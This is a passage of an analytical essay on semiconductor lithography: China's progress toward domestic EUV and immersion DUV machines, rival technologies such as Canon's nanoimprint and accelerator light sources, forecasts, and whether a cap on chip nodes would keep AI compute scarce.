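| Overlay | No EUV figure | Unknown |
| Throughput | No figure; the known sources are too weak | No |
| Uptime | No figure for the prototype | Unknown |
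| Masks | No volume supplier of EUV blanks | No |
| Resist | Research barely begun | No |

China can work on all of these problems at once. ASML faced similar ones in the mid-2000s, when the industry still lacked defect-free masks and durable light sources. VerWey quotes a speaker at a 2005 conference who predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer profitably with EUV. The problems are therefore a reason to expect that China will take a long time, but they are weak evidence that it will fail.

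### The EUV machine said to be in China

Smuggling in an EUV machine would be quicker than building one. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML executives that Washington believed one might be operating in China. ASML said it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

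American officials offered no public evidence. When Bloomberg asked for some, they declined, saying the information was sensitive. ASML argued that its machines are too big to move unnoticed and need too much servicing to run without its knowledge. Each one weighs about 180 tonnes and travels by cargo plane. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some people in the industry ridiculed the suggestion.

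ASML is probably right about whole machines, but its statement covers only what the company itself shipped, so parts could have reached China by other routes. Potkin's sources said the Shenzhen team bought ASML parts through intermediaries who concealed the final buyer, and Tom's Hardware mentions separate reports of a prototype built around an intercepted light source from Cymer. Officials who had seen traces of such parts might suspect that a complete machine had reached China.

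One smuggled machine would not end the concentration. Running 70% of the time at ASML's usual speed, it could process about 5,600 wafers a month, assuming 20 EUV exposures per wafer. That is roughly a tenth of SMIC's expected output of advanced wafers in 2026. The machine might not run for long without ASML's spare parts, and it would be much more valuable for reverse engineering.

### Immersion machines made in China

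China is closer to producing the previous generation of machine. On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. ASML's shares fell 8%, which cut its market value by about $44 billion. The next day Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the company as the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna, which has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Shanghai Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

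The fall in ASML's shares was out of proportion to those plans. An immersion machine from ASML costs nearly $90 million, so if each of the 25 Chinese machines replaced an ASML sale, ASML would lose about $2.3 billion in sales. Investors must have been worried about what might follow.

The first machines were going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing on production lines. JPMorgan analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers. Nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or overlay. The *Financial Times* compared its design with an ASML model from 2008.

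In September the *Financial Times* reported a higher target of 12 machines by the end of 2026 and named Yuliangsheng as the producer. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes that the two reports name different producers. The reports may describe the same programme, since Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

These machines also rely on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses made by Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Sources told the *Financial Times* that the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. Many other components come from Japan, and late deliveries limited the 2026 plan to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Tighter controls on parts could therefore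 slow production considerably.

Past announcements are another reason for caution. SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, and no fab has put it into use. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* puts SMEE's share of the world market at only 4% even for its strongest product, i-line machines, which use older 365 nm light. Domestic suppliers provided 18% of the lithography equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, compared with over 40% for etching and deposition.

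SMIC's tests are still a real change from 2023, when a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had ever dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. Toolmakers learn most from machines that process real wafers every day, and the AI Futures Project considers adoption by Chinese fabs a much better sign of progress than any announcement. The government has also guaranteed some demand by requiring fabs, since the end of 2025, to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

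China can't make 3 nm chips at a tolerable cost with immersion machines alone. But if it could build these machines in volume, foreign governments would lose their remaining control over its 7 nm production. Its engineers would also gain experience with wafer stages, alignment and control software, all of which an EUV machine needs.

### Whether ASML's departure would help China

The MATCH Act, a bill that would limit the sale and servicing of immersion lithography machines, has made the speed of China's progress a political question. People who think China should not get advanced lithography disagree about whether the bill would prevent that.

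The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein says the prevailing view in Washington is that Congress must tighten controls soon, while Chinese fabs still need foreign machines, because the controls will be worthless once China has its own. Senator Jim Risch, quoted in Wccftech's *China’s Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML*, supports the bill as a way to protect America's lead over China in AI.

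@lithos_graphein thinks this gets the timing backwards. Nikon makes immersion machines as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced fabs, so a Chinese newcomer with a worse machine has almost no chance while ASML's are available. Continued sales of some ASML machines keep Chinese competitors out. If ASML were forced out of China, about 350 of its immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion, would remain there. Aishengna could service them, study them part by part, and collect the data they produce. ASML uses that data to improve its designs, and even the fabs can't see it.

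ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave reporters a similar warning in October, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML's warning deserves some suspicion because the company has billions of euros of Chinese sales to protect. The engineer @lithos_graphein, by contrast, wants to restrict China's advanced chip production by other means.

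The argument that American controls on chipmaking tools expanded the market for Chinese toolmakers is convincing. The share of equipment that Chinese fabs bought from domestic suppliers rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, as the controls took hold. YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American companies before 2022 and is now moving to fabs equipped mainly with Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). State subsidies also contributed, so the controls explain only part of the shift.

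The argument about secrets is weaker. China already owns these machines, and its engineers already take ASML components apart. ASML's departure would not automatically reveal data it had hidden from its customers. More importantly, fabs that now have good reason to let ASML maintain their working scanners would have to use a Chinese company instead. That company would learn which parts fail and how to correct errors on machines printing real chips. Meanwhile, many of the machines would become less accurate, which is what the bill's supporters want.

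The urgency of a ban depends on how soon China will have its own machines in volume. If that happens within two years, a ban would hurt its fabs only briefly. If it takes ten years, a ban would hurt them for much longer, but Congress would also have time to wait and keep the ban as a threat. The case for acting now is strongest if China needs somewhere between two and ten years.

The dispute matters less for EUV, because China can't buy EUV machines and so already has every reason to build its own, whatever happens to the bill. Losing ASML's servicing might speed up the EUV programme by giving Chinese engineers more practice, but probably by no more than a year or two.

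### Why the forecasts differ

In September 2026 analysts at the bank UBS said China would probably not have a viable EUV machine within a decade, but could reach high-volume manufacturing with its own immersion machines in two to five years. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that the analysts compared patents on light sources and lasers, and concluded that China was about where ASML had been in 2004. ASML's EUV machines went into volume use 15 years later, in 2019, and the same interval would put China's in volume use in 2041.

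Patents are an imperfect guide, because a secret programme may file few of them and a strong record on light sources is weak evidence of progress on mirrors. But other specialists have reached similar conclusions. Zeiss thinks China is about 15 years behind, according to *China lags ASML by 15 years in key chipmaking technology*. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its export controls were pointless.

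Others expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project cites a prediction by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese industry alliance, told the Global Times that Chinese lithography equipment would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
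|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | – | Working chips by 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | – | Working chips by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume manufacturing in 2028–2031 | No viable machine before about 2036 |
| @lithos_graphein | Not by 2030 | – |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production in 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5 nm production in 2037–2044 |

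The EUV forecasts are for different achievements, so they conflict less than they seem to. ASML's test machine produced its first chips in 2008, 11 years before anyone could buy a product made with EUV. China could therefore make a working chip in 2030, as the people in Shenzhen hope, and still have no production machine in 2036. The term "pre-commercial" is even vaguer because, as the AI Futures Project points out, it could describe ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019.

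UBS and @lithos_graphein disagree more substantially about immersion machines. Both mean machines good enough for volume production, and some of UBS's range falls before 2030. Deliveries in 2027 should help settle the disagreement. If Aishengna ships close to 20 machines and SMIC uses them for chips it sells, UBS will look right.

### A yardstick from ASML's own history

Any estimate based on past experience rests on a single case, ASML's. ASML had its first demonstration machines in 2006, sent a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, and shipped its first production machine in 2013. The first products containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019.

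Sources disagree about when ASML built its first working EUV prototype. ASML told Reuters that it did so in 2001, but VerWey says the company only assigned a small team to build one that year, and that the team needed five more years. ASML therefore took either 18 or 13 years to get from a prototype to volume production. If China took as long after finishing its Shenzhen prototype in early 2025, it would reach volume production in 2043 or 2038.

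The AI Futures Project estimates 2037 to 2039 using a similar method. It treats the Shenzhen machine as equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, and adds the 12 to 14 years that passed before TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020. This may overstate the prototype's progress, because ASML's machine had made test chips by 2008, while the Shenzhen machine had made none and relied on parts that China can't yet produce.

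China shouldn't need as long as ASML did to build an EUV machine, because it knows that the method works and roughly how. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. China also has former ASML employees who remember many of the details, and it has more money. ASML ran short of cash in 2012 and had to raise $6 billion from Intel, Samsung and TSMC, whereas the current phase of China's main chip investment fund has about $48 billion, with lithography as one of its targets.

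The table shortens each of ASML's stages accordingly. The fast and slow figures are judgements.

| Stage | ASML | China, fast | China, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the level of ASML's 2006 machine | 5 years | 0 | 2 |
| Demonstration machine to pre-production machine | 4 years | 2 | 4 |
| Pre-production machine to first production machine | 3 years | 2 | 3 |
| First production machine to chips in volume | 6 years | 3 | 5 |
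| Total | 18 years | 7 | 14 |
| End date, counting from early 2025 | 2043 | 2032 | 2039 |

The fast case assumes that the Shenzhen machine already matches ASML's 2006 machine, that Changchun can soon make mirrors close to Zeiss's, and that work on masks and resist keeps pace. The slow case allows two years to replace the salvaged parts and assumes that knowing ASML's design helps only a little. Both assume that money stays plentiful and that China never obtains a steady supply of foreign optics. Neither includes a large gain from AI-assisted engineering, which could bring both dates forward.

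The last stage is hard to shorten because fabs find many faults only after months of continuous production. ASML worked through them with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, then the most advanced chipmakers. SMIC has less experience and its yields are already low, so its engineers would have more trouble telling whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer.

The fast schedule calls for a pre-production machine by early 2027. As of December 2026 there is no public sign of one, though there might not be if the programme is secret. The middle of the range, around 2035, looks more likely than 2032.

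China would then need to build enough machines to make chips in volume. A first-generation machine that exposed 60 wafers an hour and ran half the time could process about 1,100 wafers a month if each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures. A fab making 25,000 wafers a month would need 23 of these machines, compared with about five of ASML's modern ones. Each Chinese machine would need its own set of mirrors, so EUV production would probably be limited by how fast China could polish them.

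Volume production with EUV would bring China to roughly the 5 nm generation, but China would have to go beyond TSMC's N2 to undermine a cap set at that level. TSMC took about six years to get from its first EUV products in 2019 to volume production of N2. If SMIC took three to six years to make the same progress, it would reach N2's level between 2035 and 2045. China would therefore not undermine the sixth premise until at least the mid-2030s, unless lithography becomes much easier to develop or to do without.

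## What else could end the concentration, including the cap itself

A Chinese EUV machine could end the concentration of supply, and so could a rival in another country that finds a way to print fine chips without ASML. A cap might itself make catching up easier. The price of a fab is the main reason to expect supply to stay concentrated anyway.

### Why so few companies run leading-edge fabs

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen considers the objection that regulating fabs might push chipmakers to build many small ones elsewhere, if fabs are concentrated only because big ones are slightly cheaper to run. Branwen replies that the economies of scale are far too large for that. Chips from small fabs would cost so much more that spreading production out would itself slow progress, as the regulator wanted.

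The economies of scale come mostly from fixed costs. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a "2 nm" fab module that can start 20,000 wafers a month at $25 to 35 billion. *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵* (黃, 2026) reports that TSMC has applied for tax relief on a $22.6 billion fab it is considering in Texas, with about $14 billion going on machinery and $8.6 billion on the building and property. If a $30 billion module divides the same way, and its owner writes off the machines over five years and the building over 20, the write-off is $4.3 billion a year. That is about $18,000 per wafer at full capacity and $36,000 at half capacity.

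Cheap labour doesn't help a newcomer much. The Texas fab would employ at least 2,099 people at an average of $133,000, a payroll of about $280 million a year, which is a tenth of the annual depreciation on its machines.

Costs in most kinds of manufacturing fall as a producer's total output grows, a pattern known as the experience curve. Branwen cites research that found it in about 60 technologies. A fab that has made a million wafers therefore has an advantage over a newcomer, even one with the same machines.

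Branwen expected costs to climb quickly. The figures below are not adjusted for inflation, and the fabs differ in size, so they show only a rough trend.

| Year | Cost of a leading-edge fab |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | $2 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion |
| 2026 | $25–35 billion |

One writer Branwen quotes thought the cost of a fab was doubling every three years, which would have turned the $5 billion fab of 2010 into a $200 billion fab by 2026. The actual doubling time has been about six years. Branwen thought a fab might pass $100 billion, after inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s. At the actual rate, a fab would pass $100 billion around 2037 before adjusting for inflation, and later after adjusting. Costs have risen as Branwen expected, but somewhat more slowly. Twenty companies made chips at the 130 nm node, five did at 22/20 nm, and three run leading-edge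 fabs today.

The gap between those three is large. TSMC may spend up to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to TechSpot. Intel raised $20 billion by selling shares in August, which wouldn't pay for a single "2 nm" module, and its foundry business lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불*. 권 gives 2028 as Intel's target for volume production of 14A, its next node. A month earlier, Chang's *Insight* (2026) described that date as slipping beyond 2030.

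Even TSMC can't add a fab quickly. It would start building in Texas in 2027 and begin production in 2031. It has budgeted most of the tool spending for 2030, according to *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026).

Scale mainly keeps out companies that need to make a profit. Governments can fund fabs that lose money, and several already do. The United States owns 9.9% of Intel, Japan supports Rapidus, and China's main chip fund could pay for one and a half "2 nm" modules. American and Japanese subsidies add chipmakers in countries whose cooperation a cap would need anyway, so only Chinese subsidies are a real exception to Branwen's argument.

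Hard drives offer a partial test of whether a setback spreads an industry's production across more companies. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region with about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. Backblaze, the online backup company whose figures Branwen uses, didn't get back to its pre-flood cost per gigabyte until September 2013. Production did not shift to many small makers, and an industry that once had scores of manufacturers ended up with three. Mergers already under way explain much of that, and a flood is a poor model of a lasting rule, but the case fits Branwen's view better than the objection.

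### Canon's stamp

The economies of scale that protect fab owners don't protect ASML from a cheaper way of printing chip patterns. Canon already sells one that works without projecting an image.

Nanoimprint lithography stamps a pattern into liquid resist. The machine puts tiny droplets of resist on the wafer and presses a transparent template into them, so that the liquid fills the pattern cut into the template. Ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the machine lifts the template away. The template's shape sets the line width, not the wavelength of the light, so the machine needs neither EUV light nor Zeiss's mirrors.

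Most of nanoimprint's difficulties come from pressing the template into liquid resist on the wafer. A particle trapped under the template can damage it, and the template then repeats the flaw across the wafer. The template also has to carry the pattern at full size, so a 14 nm line on the wafer needs a 14 nm line on the template. On an EUV mask, the same line is 56 nm wide because the mask's pattern is four times larger than the image it prints. The machine must also align each layer with the one below while pressing the template into the resist.

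Canon put its nanoimprint machine on sale in October 2023. It said the machine could print lines 14 nm wide, which it equated with the "5 nm" node, and might reach 10 nm with better templates. The machine's publicly known users include a research consortium in Texas and the memory maker Kioxia, which have used it for research and trials. Memory chips are the natural first product because they have spare cells to replace faulty ones. Processors have far less redundancy, so they tolerate fewer defects.

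Prinano, a Chinese start-up in Hangzhou, is trying the same method on easier chips. Uko (2026), in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*, reports the company's claim that it has made photonic chips, which carry signals as light, on 200 mm wafers without DUV machines and at 90% lower cost. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, notes a debate over Prinano's volumes, yields and value for other kinds of chip. Photonic chips usually have larger features and fewer critical layers than processors, so Prinano's work shows little about alignment and defects, the two hardest problems.

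Canon itself probably wouldn't spread the technology to China. The international list of dual-use goods already covers imprint machines that can print features of 45 nm or less, and Canon's chief executive said in 2023 that he didn't expect to be able to sell the machine in China.

### Light from particle accelerators

Two American start-ups want to make short-wavelength light with a particle accelerator instead of molten tin. The accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through an undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side, and the swinging electrons give off light. Its wavelength is:

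wavelength = magnet period × (1 + K²/2) / (2γ²)

The magnet period is the distance over which the poles repeat, K measures the strength of the magnets, and γ is the electrons' energy divided by their energy at rest. With a period of 3 cm and K equal to 1, electrons of about 660 million electronvolts produce EUV light at 13.5 nm. Raising their energy by a factor of 2.6 shortens the wavelength to 2 nm. Engineers can choose the wavelength by changing the electrons' energy, which they can't do with a tin source.

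Substrate, a San Francisco company, wants to replace the whole EUV scanner. Tom's Hardware infers that the company uses soft X-rays, with wavelengths of 1 to 10 nm. At 4 nm and a k1 of 0.3, printing a 12 nm half-pitch takes a numerical aperture of 0.1, against 0.33 for standard EUV, so the optics can focus a much narrower cone of light. But the mirrors reflect X-rays well only at shallow angles, and the process needs new resists. Each 4 nm photon also carries 3.4 times as much energy as an EUV photon, so the same dose contains about 30% as many photons and its relative random variation is about 1.8 times as large. EUV fabs already struggle with this variation at their finest pitches.

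Substrate has published images of test patterns with features 12 nm wide and irregularly placed holes 30 nm apart. Standard EUV can print straight lines at a 26 nm pitch, but scattered holes are harder to print than lines, so the result is impressive if it holds up. According to SemiAnalysis, Substrate also claims an overlay of 1.6 nm or better and wafers at half the present cost, claims that SemiAnalysis calls extraordinary. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, expressed disbelief that a start-up with no product for sale had received so much press coverage.

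Substrate's cost claim is the least convincing. Bits&Chips reports that the company aims to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by the end of the decade. Lithography is perhaps a third of that cost. Single exposures would also remove some etching and deposition steps, but even a free scanner could not cut the total by nine-tenths. Substrate has also not publicly shown a working processor, which is much harder to make than test patterns on one layer.

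xLight, chaired by the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, wants to replace only the light source. It is building a free-electron laser, in which the light pushes the electrons into tight bunches that emit in step and so make a much stronger beam. One laser outside the fab would feed several scanners at once, according to Converge Digest. In June the US government finalised $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York (NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*). Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reports that the company was in talks to raise a further $350 million.

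xLight plans to demonstrate the laser on existing EUV machines from 2028, so it has printed nothing yet. If it succeeds, ASML's customers get more light and the mirrors stay as indispensable as before. xLight also talks of wavelengths down to 2 nm, but ASML's mirrors reflect only the wavelength that their layers match, so 2 nm light would need new optics and in effect a new scanner.

### What a rival in a friendly country would change

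| Technology | Shown by late 2026 | What it would replace | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon's nanoimprint | 14 nm lines; research and trials | EUV machine and mirrors | Japan |
| Prinano's nanoimprint | Photonic chips on 200 mm wafers | DUV machine, for photonic chips | China |
| Substrate's X-rays | Test patterns with 12 nm features | EUV machine, mirrors and light source | United States |
| xLight's laser | Nothing on wafers | Light source only | United States |

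Success at Canon or Substrate would do little to weaken the denial of tools to China, because Japan and the United States could refuse to export the new machine as they refuse to export the old ones. It would weaken a cap much more. At present, the United States, the Netherlands and Germany can each stop production alone. In the earlier example, where each of three governments had a 20% chance of refusing, the chance of a halt was 49%.

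If Substrate's machine worked and needed only American approval, a Dutch or German refusal would no longer stop the supply, and the chance of a halt would fall to 20%, the chance that Washington refuses. If instead Canon's machine could do the same work with only Japanese approval, the supply would stop only if Japan and at least one of the other three countries refused, a chance of about 10%. The supply could therefore become much harder to shut off even if it stayed entirely among allies.

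None of these machines looks likely to make processors in volume before the 2030s. Canon is the furthest along, but it has not yet shown that a stamp can make large logic chips with few enough defects.

### Whether AI makes EUV easier to copy

AI could also help engineers copy ASML's machine faster. A small American project from 2026 combines AI with a different light source. Inversion Semiconductor is developing an X-ray source in which a laser turns gas into plasma and magnets make the resulting electrons wiggle. In August, 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026) reported that the company had won a US Energy Department award meant to promote AI in science and engineering. Inversion shares the $750,000 award with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and had also raised $500,000. Together, the two sums equal about two hours of ASML's research spending, which the article puts at $5 billion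 a year. Inversion says a test scanner is still years away. The award shows interest in the idea but is weak evidence of how much time AI saves.

The evidence is firmer for one design task, calculating the deliberate distortions in a mask's pattern. Nvidia moved that calculation to its AI chips and reported that it ran 40 to 60 times faster, and that a machine-learning method then doubled the speed again. TSMC began using the software in production in 2024. The software helps a fab make better use of a scanner it already has, but doesn't help anyone polish the mirrors needed to build one.

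AI can plausibly shorten much of the other desk work too, such as laying out the optics, simulating the tin plasma, writing control software and finding faults in sensor data. Physical work is harder to shorten. Zeiss has to polish and measure each mirror repeatedly, and testing whether a mirror survives a year of tin droplets requires running a source for many months, though harsher tests can shorten the wait. AI also needs data to learn from, and an imitator with one prototype has very little of the scanner data that @lithos_graphein considers valuable to ASML.

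A simple calculation shows why the split matters. If desk work takes up a share *s* of a project and AI makes it *a* times faster, then:

new time = old time × [(1 − s) + s/a]

China seems most likely to reach volume production with EUV around 2035, a little over eight years from now. If desk work is 30% of an eight-year project and AI speeds it up tenfold, the project would take 5.8 years. Even infinitely fast desk work would shorten it only to 5.6 years.

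The estimate changes a lot if AI also reduces the number of physical trials, by predicting which coating or polishing step will work before anyone tries it. Halving the physical work as well brings the total down to about three years, which would mean 2030. The 30% and the halving are guesses. The main uncertainty is whether better models can replace trial and error at the polishing bench and in the fab, and a mask calculation that runs 60 times faster is almost no evidence either way. I expect AI to bring the date forward by a couple of years, with a real chance of more.

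### How a cap gives followers a fixed target

AI would speed up progress at ASML and TSMC as well as at their rivals. This keeps the two companies ahead if the policy is only to deny rivals the technology, but under a cap they would have to leave their own improvements unused.

@lithos_graphein thinks "Time is Washington's friend", because the chips China makes with the machines it can buy today will become obsolete. They will become obsolete only if the leading chipmakers keep improving. @lithos_graphein doesn't discuss a cap, so applying this point to one is an inference, as are the numbers that follow.

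Suppose a follower is three nodes behind and advances one node every three years. SMIC is in roughly this position, since its N+3 process falls a little short of 5 nm and it still has to reach 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. The table shows how many nodes behind the leader the follower is in three cases.

| Years from now | Leader frozen by a cap | Leader gains a node every 3 years | Leader gains a node every 2 years |
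|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 behind | 3 behind | 3 behind |
| 3 | 2 behind | 3 behind | 3.5 behind |
| 6 | 1 behind | 3 behind | 4 behind |
| 9 | Level | 3 behind | 4.5 behind |
| 12 | 1 ahead | 3 behind | 5 behind |

The follower does the same work in every column. It catches up with a leader that keeps advancing only if it is faster, but it catches up with a frozen leader in nine years and can then overtake it.

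SMIC won't advance this regularly. It will probably wait for a Chinese EUV machine and then move faster. But the earlier estimate that SMIC will reach N2's level between 2035 and 2045 implies roughly three to six years per node from 2027, so the example is close to the optimistic end of that range.

A cap might also speed up the follower. TSMC's development engineers would have less to develop, and China already offers large signing bonuses to people with their skills. ASML and Zeiss would lose most of their reason to pay for the next generation of optics. Their decline would be slower if governments regulated the fabs and let ASML keep selling machines.

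The cap would also change what new toolmakers compete on. Today a rival to ASML has to print finer lines than a machine that keeps getting better. With the node fixed, it would instead have to print N2's lines more cheaply. Canon and Substrate already promise lower costs. Nikon or Canon would need a decade or more to match ASML, and that work would be easier to finance if the machine they were copying wouldn't be outdated by the time they finished.

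However, the experience curve favors TSMC, which would lower its costs and raise its yield as it kept making N2 wafers. A company that reached N2 nine years late would have trouble selling its chips at a profit. A cap could thus leave the business concentrated while any government willing to pay gained the ability to make the chips.

### Whether joining or denial would hold the follower back

A supporter of the cap can answer that China, if it signed the agreement, would also have to stop at N2. It could catch up without breaching the cap, and the world's best chips would be no better than before.

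That answer is right about the cap, but it doesn't show that the concentration would last. By the time China caught up, it would own machines and suppliers that no other government controlled, so refusing to sell it an ASML scanner would no longer hurt it. Compliance would depend on inspectors and on China's wish to stay under the cap. If China withdrew, the table suggests it could be a full node ahead three years later, unless the others restarted work at once.

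If a follower such as China doesn't sign, the alternative is to deny it EUV machines, parts and servicing, which would slow it under a cap just as it does now. At six years per node instead of three, a follower three nodes behind would need 18 years to catch up instead of nine. Denial matters more under a cap than without one, because the leaders could not stay ahead by advancing. But it would only delay the follower's catching up, and it would have to hold for the whole period.

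The leaders could also reserve the right to resume moving to smaller nodes if an outsider came within one node of the cap, which happens after six years in the example. The threat would be credible at first because TSMC would have A16 ready to start, but it would weaken as engineers left and suppliers closed their development lines. Resuming would also end the cap, which is a poor outcome for anyone who wanted the cap to limit AI.

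How much this matters depends on what the delay is for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which concentrated chipmaking makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter. Governments might want, for example, chips that count their own operations, so that inspectors could check the size of a training run. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. A programme that began in 2027 would finish between 2032 and 2035.

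That is about when China might reach N2's level on the early estimate. The sixth premise can therefore hold for a cap that starts soon and gives time for something else, but it fails for a permanent cap.

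## What keeps growing when the node is fixed

Even a cap that every government obeyed would slow AI only if it kept computing power scarce, which is the seventh premise. The computing power that AI developers have is a product:

total computing power = number of AI chips × performance per chip

What they can do with it also depends on their software:

usable capability = total computing power × algorithmic efficiency

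Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computation to train a model of a given ability. If it doubles, one data centre can do what used to take two. A node cap limits only performance per chip, and only partly, because chips also get faster with more silicon, a better design or less precise arithmetic.

### What one node step adds

TSMC publishes its own figures for each step, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node* gives the older ones. A customer can get the full speed gain or the full power saving, but not both.

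| Step | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | +15% | −30% | – |
| N5 to N3E | +18% | −34% | 1.3× |
| N3E to N2P | +18% | −36% | 1.15× |
| N2P to A16 | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to 1.10× |
| N2 to A14 | up to +15% | up to −30% | over 1.2× (logic only) |

N2P is the version of "2 nm" that TSMC expects most customers to use, and N3E is a "3 nm" process from 2023. If the gain is used for speed, a given area of silicon does 1.15 × 1.18 = 1.36 times as much work on N2P as on N3E. If it is used to cut power, each watt does 1 / 0.64 = 1.56 times as much. The step took about three years, so the gain was roughly 11% a year per unit of silicon or 16% a year per watt.

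A cap at N2 would not constrain AI chips for some time. According to the treaty notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most AI chips use versions of TSMC's "5 nm" process. The cap would still allow a move from N5 to N2P, which would let the same amount of silicon do about 2.1 times as much work, or the same amount of power do about 2.4 times as much.

### How Nvidia gained more without a new node

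Nvidia's H100 AI chip, from the Hopper generation, uses TSMC's 4N process. The B200, from the next generation, Blackwell, uses 4NP, which AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* describes as a better-performing version of 4N. The transistor counts and areas below come from an Nvidia presentation by Tirumala and Wong (2024), and the other figures come from SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100*.

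| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6 |
| Silicon area | 814 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 2.0 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 2.27 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.39 |
| Power | 700 W | 1,000 W | 1.43 |

Most of the B200's gain over the H100 came from using more silicon. Nvidia joined two dies, each about as large as a scanner can expose, and sold them as one chip. SemiAnalysis calculates that the B200 does only about 14% more work per unit of silicon.

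Size does not explain the whole gain, though. Work per watt rose by a factor of 1.59 (2.27 divided by 1.43), slightly more than the step from N3E to N2P offers. A larger chip can spread its work over more transistors and run each one more slowly, which takes less energy per operation. Nvidia's B100, a Blackwell chip limited to the same 700 watts as the H100, does 77% more work. A designer under a node cap could therefore save electricity by using more wafers.

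Blackwell also shows why a density cap has to be defined for standard circuits rather than whole chips. Nvidia fitted about 130 million transistors into each square millimetre, up from 98 million on the H100, with hardly any change in the process. A regulator who measured whole chips would have recorded a 32% rise, twice what TSMC reports for its move to "2 nm".

The B200 can also do arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't. It performs 9,000 trillion of these operations a second, about 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit rate. That is a large gain where a model works well enough at the lower precision. Designers can halve the precision at most twice more, because that would leave a single bit.

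Chipmakers can keep adding silicon to each package for longer. TSMC plans to produce packages with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory in 2028. A wafer-sized system, 40 times the largest area a scanner can expose at once, should follow in 2029, although TSMC (2025) had scheduled it for 2027. A ten-die package could do five times the work of a B200 at the same node. It would also use five times as much logic silicon, so a limit on advanced production should count wafers or silicon area rather than chips.

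### How many more wafers a year's machines allow

Even without a new node, ASML's deliveries increase the number of advanced wafers that fabs can make. A machine rated at 220 wafers an hour that runs 70% of the time can process about 5,600 wafers a month if each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. The 65 standard machines that ASML can build in 2026 would therefore add about 365,000 wafers a month, or 4.4 million a year.

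The table adds ASML's planned machines to those already installed outside China, assuming that machines from before 2026 expose 160 wafers an hour and that none are retired.

| End of year | Standard machines added | Machines in fabs | Wafers a month, at 20 EUV exposures each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | about 275 | 1.1 million |
| 2026 | 65 | about 340 | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 85 | about 425 | 2.0 million |
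| 2028 | 110 | about 535 | 2.6 million |

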